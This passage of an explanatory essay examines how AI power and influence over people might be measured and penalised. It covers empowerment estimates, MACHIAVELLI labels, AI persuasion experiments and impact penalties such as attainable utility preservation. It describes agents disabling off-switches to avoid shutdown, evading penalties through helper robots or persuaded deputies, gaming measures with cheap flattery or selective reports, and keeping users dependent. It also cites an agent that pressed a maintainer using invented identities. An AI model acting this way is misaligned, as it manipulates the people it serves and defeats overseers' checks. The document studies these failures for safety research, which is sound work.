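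Song and colleagues checked the method on text versions of two games for which they could calculate the right answers directly: a small grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The estimates for individual states correlated with the right answers at 0.80 to 0.94. When another model reworded the grid's descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that counts each wording as a new state. The results for the reworded Hanoi puzzle are harder to interpret, because the main results give a typical error of 0.13 bits, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.03 bits when the right answer was 0.30.

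The next experiments used WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out errands. On the imitation Reddit, GPT-4o had 0.71 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for o3. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment tended to earn more reward (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, though with only four models per site). Across all four sites, the correlation was 0.39.

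In one test resembling a search for power, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. The estimate can fall below zero even though true empowerment can't. The estimator had no information that logging in mattered, so the method might help to flag an agent that is gaining access it shouldn't have.

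It would be less useful for flagging an agent that is gaining influence over a person. Song and colleagues state that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. More precisely, another party's response is counted only if it changes what the agent later sees, and even then it is not separated from everything else the agent sees. On a retail task in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, small models invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages. As with the official's typefaces, EELMA scored this as high empowerment, although the models were failing at nearly everything.

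An auditor could adapt the method by using only the official's later decisions as the future observation. This would estimate the transfer empowerment the assistant actually exercised, provided it varied what it said. Such estimates are needed because an AI agent can try to influence people without resources of its own. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had used invented identities to press a software maintainer to accept its code.

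### Labelling power in text games

An older benchmark did count social influence, by giving it a label of its own. Pan and co-authors released MACHIAVELLI in 2023. It contains 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios. Language models labelled the scenarios, and the researchers used human labels mainly to check the results. As Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe it, the benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and divides it into four parts:

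- physical energy, in watts
- money
- influence on other characters' well-being
- social influence, meaning effects on the social status of the agent or others

An agent's power is the sum of these labels over a playthrough, averaged over several playthroughs.

The separate label distinguishes social influence from money, but only because people had already decided what counts as social, as with Dahl's definition. It also covers only part of an agent's influence over people. An honest report could change an official's decision without changing anyone's status, so it might score zero. The labels also count only what an agent did in the game, so a character who could have influenced the whole court but kept quiet would get no credit.

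To steer agents, Mujtaba and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each label from the text of a scenario and a choice, then used them to adjust a trained agent's choices as it played. On ten of the games, an agent trained only to earn points scored 173 for physical power, 151 for money and 167 for social influence, where a random player scores 100. When the classifiers alone determined the choices, the scores fell to 89, 92 and 58. Game points also fell, from 29.7 to 11.9, which is what a random player earns.

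The separate scores show that social influence was the easiest of the three to steer away from, which a single total would not have shown. But the characters' reactions in these games are scripted, so researchers have to test real people to find out how they react.

### Measuring persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They randomly assigned each person to chat by text with an AI system trying to persuade them, a human trying to do the same, or an AI system discussing a neutral topic. Random assignment makes the comparison an intervention, whereas EELMA's transcripts involve none. Nobody was told whether their partner was human.

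The first three experiments covered ten positions on UK policy. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion 13.9 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses, moved opinion 6.0 points less than the AI. After coaching with a tool that let them practise against the same AI, they still moved it 4.1 points less. In the third experiment, canvassers from a fundraising firm moved opinion 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI.

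Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups this number closely tracked how far opinions moved.

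Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect lying (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers did not assign falsehoods at random, so these associations may not be causal. Still, they make it harder to justify deriving a response model from theory. In the informational case, *p* can't exceed 0.6 because the official allows for the agent's unsound recommendations. That limit may not protect real listeners if they can't tell which claims are false.

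The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people chose to give to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, or to the neutral AI. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. An auditor could therefore report Claude's effect as 21.3 pence or 14.7 pence, depending on whether a charity would otherwise send nobody or send canvassers.

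### From a measured effect to *p*

None of these figures is a *p*. An extra 21 pence per person could mean that one person in five gives the whole pound or that everyone gives a fifth of it. Petition results are easier to convert to a *p*, because each person either signs or doesn't.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested eight real petitions on 14,779 UK adults. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. A persuasive chat with an AI system, lasting about seven minutes on average, raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral chat in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second.

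A 19.7-percentage-point increase in signing gives a POWER of 0.5 + 0.197/6, or 0.533. This calculation assumes that the agent can choose only between the neutral chat and the persuasive one, that everyone responds with the same probabilities, and that goals assign signing and not signing independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The share of people who would have signed anyway doesn't affect the result, because the goals reward signing and not signing equally on average.

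That share does matter for the other two columns of the table. The official in the permit cases refuses unless the agent acts, so the matching *p* is the chance of winning over someone who would not otherwise have signed. This assumes that the persuasive chat puts nobody off. The sensor for empowerment is the signature. The shares are illustrative, and the conversions are not from the paper.

| Would have signed anyway | *p* among the rest | POWER | Empowerment |
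|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.533 | 0.11 bits |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.533 | 0.05 bits |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.533 | 0.03 bits |

For the same measured effect, *p* rises, POWER stays constant and empowerment falls. Empowerment falls because a signature is weaker evidence of which chat took place when many people sign after either one. An auditor comparing two petitions by empowerment alone could conclude that the agent had four times as much influence over one as over the other, even though it added the same number of signatures to both.

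The figure of 19.7 is also an average over eight persuasion strategies, while *p* is the highest probability the agent can bring about. The best strategy, which let the model combine all the others, added 23.7 points and would give a POWER of 0.540. Its measured effect is probably slightly too high because it was selected as the largest of eight, but an untested message might do better.

The auditor also cannot save effort by measuring opinions instead of signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across strategies, the effects on opinions and signatures were not significantly correlated. Which message counts as the most influential can therefore depend on whether the sensor measures a person's belief or her decision.

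### Who moves, and for how long

An effect of 19.7 points could mean that everyone is slightly persuadable, or that one person in five is completely persuadable and the rest can't be persuaded at all. If nobody would have signed anyway, the agent's average POWER over a person is 0.533 in both cases. In the second case, its POWER is 0.667 over one person in five and 0.5 over the others. Average empowerment is 0.11 bits in the first case but 0.20 in the second if the agent can tell who is persuadable, since it then has a full bit over each of those people. An auditor concerned with one particular official can't tell from an average how persuadable that official is.

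In exploratory analyses of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while actions changed mostly among people who already had. An official who dislikes a project might therefore come to think better of it and still refuse the permit. If so, applying the 0.197 figure to her would overstate the agent's influence.

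The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from the persuasion experiments. Among those who answered the policy questions again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment got a new £1 to divide, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. If the effect on signing faded as much as the effect on opinion, a *p* of 0.20 would become 0.03 and POWER would be 0.505. The horizon in the model therefore matters at least as much as the choice of measure.

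That estimate is for a single conversation with a stranger. A person who consults the same assistant every day may have her opinion reinforced before it fades, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. Reputational influence can hardly appear in experiments like these, because nobody deals with an identifiable partner long enough to learn whether it keeps its promises. The experiments also leave out people the audience already knows, such as an old mentor. The researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts.

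The participants also differ from officials. They volunteered for paid online studies, and the most they could lose was a pound or a little privacy. An official has files to consult, colleagues who may object and a decision she might have to defend. That could make her harder to influence, but she may also be busier and have used the assistant for a year without trouble, which could make her easier to influence. To estimate her *p*, an auditor would have to randomly vary the assistant's advice across mock applications, give no advice on some, and follow the same officials for months.

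## Using a power measure as a penalty

Designers can't list every kind of damage an AI system might do. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) therefore propose *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a method that uses a general penalty based on attainable utility. In their example, designers give a factory robot a slightly wrong reward. They can correct the reward later, but that won't help if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Broken equipment interferes with many goals, so a robot that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will probably keep the right one attainable too, even if nobody has written it down.

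The designer first chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which need not resemble the task. For each goal *i*, *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* now, in state *s*, and pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the differences:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)|

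The agent then maximizes its task reward *R* minus a charge:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)

The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is, and the division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

The penalty is as large for gaining ability as for losing it. If an agent expects its operators to shut it down unless it disables its off-switch, a penalty on losses alone would allow it to disable the switch, because nearly every goal would be more attainable than if the agent were off.

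Relative reachability works as a penalty in the same way. Turner and colleagues derive it as a special case of AUP, in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one state and the penalty counts only losses in the agent's ability to reach it.

### From five grids to language models

The 2019 tests used five small grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling its off-switch, putting a vase it had just rescued back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to a human. An agent that planned nine steps ahead with AUP passed all five. Relative reachability passed three, and an ordinary learning agent passed two. A version of AUP that penalized only losses failed the off-switch test, as expected from the argument above. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. Turner and colleagues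 expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used their baseline and penalized gains, so the results are stronger evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself.

Turner later reported that AUP also worked in larger environments based on Conway's *Game of Life*, without sacrificing performance on the task. He said in his dissertation that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the formula for language-model agents, replacing attainable values with scores from overseers such as smaller models. The resulting penalty no longer measures power, so it responds to persuasion only if the persuasion changes some overseer's score.

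In none of the grids could the agent talk to anyone. The human in the second one is an obstacle that moves.

### Influence that costs nothing

Suppose the agent wants a permit, which is worth 1 to it, and the auxiliary goals concern only the money in its account. It can lodge a formal appeal, which always succeeds but takes 40% of its budget, or it can ask the official, who defers to it nine times in ten. Without a penalty it would appeal, because 1 is more than 0.9. With λ at 0.67, the default in the grids, the appeal costs 0.67 × 0.4, or 0.27, and leaves a net 0.73. Asking costs nothing and is still worth 0.9, so the agent asks. (This example and the other permit calculations below are not from the papers.)

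The penalty has moved the agent from spending money to using a person's deference. A designer who looked only at the accounts would think the penalty had worked. In the grids, the random auxiliary goals gave every state its own reward, so they would have covered the official's decision if it had been part of the state. A designer who picks practical goals about money, equipment and energy loses that protection.

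### Paying to be trustworthy

Now suppose the auxiliary goals reward a grant or a refusal, with independent uniform rewards as before, and there are enough goals for averages to hold. In the reputational case, sending the official the figures the agent promised her raises the agent's average attainable value from 0.5 to 0.667. The increase is a third of 0.5, so the penalty is 0.67/3, or 0.22. The agent will break its promise unless sending the figures adds more than 0.22 to its task reward.

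The agent would incur the same penalty of 0.22 for winding up the matching machine. The formula includes the effect of the official's trust but doesn't measure it separately, so the designer can't exempt honest dealing without also exempting the machine.

The penalty also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a mail program sends the figures automatically unless the agent cancels them, the agent is penalized 0.17 for breaking the promise and nothing for keeping it. The official would see no difference between the two arrangements.

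The penalty also applies when the agent loses influence. Suppose the mentor could teach the official to judge projects for herself, and she would then ignore his requests. His average attainable value would fall from 0.65 to 0.5, giving him a penalty of 0.15. A penalty on losses alone would be the same size. Either penalty therefore gives an assistant a reason to keep its users dependent on it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies the underlying problem, which is that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

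### Gaining influence and using it

Persuading someone with influence the agent already has may barely change what the agent could do afterwards, so AUP may penalize the persuasion very little.

The table gives the penalty for five actions. In the first two rows, the official makes one lasting decision. In the other rows, she decides on a new project every day, and the discount factor is 0.996 per day, the same as the default for each step in the grids.

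| What the agent does | Charge |
|---|---|
| Sends the promised figures before tonight's deadline | 0.22 |
| Asks for the lasting permit, as her old mentor | 0.15 |
| Does her a favour that wins her lasting deference, on the only day it can | 0.20 |
| Does the same favour, but could equally do it tomorrow | Under 0.001 |
| Asks for today's permit, when she already defers to it | 0.001 |

The mentor's penalty for a lasting permit is 0.15 because the permit removes his option of leaving the project refused. None of the penalty comes from his influence over the official. A penalty that counted only gains in ability would not penalize the request at all. When a new project comes up every day, he keeps nearly all his future options after asking, so he can get one unsound project after another approved with a penalty of only about 0.001 each.

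The fourth row reflects a weakness that Turner and colleagues call delayed effects. The value of doing nothing is calculated as if the agent waits one step and then pursues each auxiliary goal as well as it can. For many of those goals, that would mean doing the favour tomorrow. Doing it today therefore gains only one day of deference, and the penalty covers only that day. A promise with a deadline incurs a penalty of 0.22, while a campaign of flattery that the agent could start at any time incurs almost none.

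Their remedy is to compare the two choices several steps later, with the agent doing nothing in between. This detects the disabled off-switch, because the shutdown would have happened within those steps, but not the flattery, because the agent could wait nine days and still begin on the tenth.

### Letting someone else act

The researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that an agent can keep its own attainable values steady while another agent acts on its behalf. In his example, a robot wants to reach a blue button, and the single auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. The robot assembles a second robot beside it. At every stage of the assembly, the first robot could still walk straight to the red button in the same number of steps, so its penalty is zero. It programs the second robot to stay out of the way if the first robot heads for the red button, and otherwise to do whatever the first robot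 wants. The first robot then stands still permanently, which by definition incurs no penalty, whatever the second robot does.

If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the second robot is somewhat restricted, because it must not let the red button become easier to reach. But it can take a short corridor close to that button, which the first robot would be penalized for entering. In one layout, the second robot needs 9 steps and the first would need 28 to avoid the penalty, so building a helper saves steps if it takes fewer than 19 and triggers no penalty itself. Penalties for losses are harder to avoid. If the first robot has to give its helper its only pair of legs, it is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button.

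The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If the second robot obeyed shouted orders, the first could order it onto the red button, which would raise the first robot's attainable value. Armstrong concluded that helpers undermine AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve it.

An agent that can persuade people doesn't need to build a helper. Suppose there are a hundred auxiliary goals, each about a different permit, and the official's deputy can get permits through. If the deputy obeys the agent, the agent's attainable value changes for all hundred goals, but if he takes no orders and is only convinced of the merits of one project, it changes for one. The penalty is then about a hundredth as large, and the agent incurs it only at the moment it convinces him. It can then fall silent while he campaigns.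 The agent is therefore penalised less for lasting conviction than for obedience, though conviction may be harder to undo.

In the discussion of Armstrong's objection, a commenter argued that the formula has this loophole because it doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. He expected robust measures to need details about the environment, much as people use a child's age to decide who is responsible for a broken vase. Turner replied that responsibility was a "red herring" and that there was already evidence of simple measures scaling to complex environments. The commenter also considered removing part of the formula, but feared that the agent would then stop people from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal. Turner thought that, with this change, an agent that could observe the whole world would stop people from pursuing the goal, but that the change might be a decent idea if the agent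 couldn't observe everything.

Turner's evidence answers the worry that the method works only in tiny grids, but it doesn't test Armstrong's loophole, because that would require an environment containing someone the agent could build or recruit. In his answer about the changed formula, Turner also concedes that an agent might restrict people to keep its own penalty low.

### Removing the reward for one route

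A designer can make one kind of influence useless to the agent instead of penalizing influence in general. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world's state *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example. They score each action by the reward the agent would have earned if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default action, so any benefit the action produces by changing that state isn't counted.

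The paper's first example is a robot fetching an ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short route. AUP discourages changes to the agent's options, whereas this method removes the agent's incentive to use the person as a means.

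In the informational case, the designer would mark the official's belief about the project. If the default is silence, the score is calculated as if she still thinks the project is 30% likely to be sound and refuses it. A selective report then earns the agent 0 instead of 0.6, and a truthful report also earns 0. If the default is a truthful report, every report earns 0.3, including a false one. With either default, the agent has no reason to mislead or inform her. The mentor still earns 0.9 by asking, because his request does not work by changing her belief, so the designer would have to mark her deference separately.

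Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system, which picks articles for users. The users grow more interested in whatever they see and more loyal after good recommendations. The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, assuming that earning loyalty through good service is acceptable. With the method, preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed as much as before. If a designer treated the official's confidence in the agent like loyalty, the agent would keep the full benefit of being reliable, but also of winning her trust in order to betray it.

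Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove. For effects that last more than one step, the designer also can't identify the score from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions.

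### Charging for changes in the person

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) puts the user's preferences directly into the objective. The objective scores each item the recommender chooses by how well it suits three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, her original ones, and the ones she would have developed with a recommender that picked at random. If the recommender has substantially changed her preferences, its choices will suit the first set but not the other two.

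With simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on their current preferences, −0.08 on their original ones and −1.09 on those they would have had under the random recommender. A recommender trained on all three scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Its engagement score was about 30% lower, but it stayed much closer to what users would otherwise have wanted. Because the researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting preferences, these results don't show how much real systems shift them.

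The method treats some changes as acceptable and the rest as suspect. A similar but cruder penalty on the official's beliefs shows why that is risky. Suppose the agent is penalized by the distance between the official's belief and 0.3, the value it would have if the agent stayed silent. A truthful report moves her belief to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, an average shift of 0.42. A selective report moves it to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, an average shift of 0.24. The honest agent's penalty is nearly twice the selective agent's, and the mentor, who doesn't change the official's belief, gets no penalty.

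A better formula might not solve this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence as any change in how a person's preferences, beliefs or emotions develop, compared with how they would develop if the system never acted. In their main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and approve of afterwards. They point out that the same states, actions and rewards could also describe a case where the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone may not determine whether it is legitimate.

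The paper compares eight objectives that treat Bob's earlier and later selves in different ways. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful. The most protective objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. An honest report about one project could well pass that test, since the official would be glad of it both before and after receiving it. In Bob's case, the system can pass only by doing nothing. Making the system short-sighted isn't a reliable alternative, because that prevents manipulation that takes many steps but not clickbait, which is rewarded immediately.

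All these remedies require someone to make judgements that AUP was supposed to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues' method needs a list of delicate states and a default action, while the 2022 recommender needs a set of trusted changes and a model of how users choose.

### When the agent understands people better than the measure does

Each of these penalties relies on a model of how people respond, and the agent also uses one when it plans. If the agent's model improves and the penalty's doesn't, the agent will find methods that work better than the penalty assumes. Suppose the designers' model has the official ignoring all requests, while the agent has discovered that she defers to it and that asking brings a grant nine times in ten. The agent then gets no penalty for asking, because asking changes nothing in the designers' model. Since methods the designers understand are penalized, the penalty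 pushes the agent towards methods they don't understand.

In their recommender experiments, Carroll and colleagues also trained systems on a learned model of the users and scored them with both that model and the true dynamics. The unpenalized recommender's total over the three sets of preferences was 7.17 under the learned model but 3.36 under the true dynamics. The penalized recommender's totals were 15.15 and 15.52. The learned model still ranked the two systems correctly, but it greatly overestimated the score of the one that changed users most.

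The designers could close the gap by letting the penalty use the agent's own model, but they would then depend on the agent's account of how people react, which they may be unable to check. If the measure counts only what the agent knows how to do, the agent is also penalized for learning about people. An agent that looked up the true share of sound projects would raise its average attainable value from 0.5 to 0.567 and incur a penalty of 0.09, even if it wanted the figure only to give better advice.

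A list of delicate states can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the designers mark the official's beliefs and her deference as delicate. If the agent learns that she grants more on days when colleagues have praised her, it can arrange the praise. One precaution is to keep comparing predicted responses with real ones. Carroll and colleagues found that errors in predicting users' visible choices were a good sign that the assumed choice model was wrong. This check could reveal that the official now grants more often than predicted, but only after the agent has begun to influence her.
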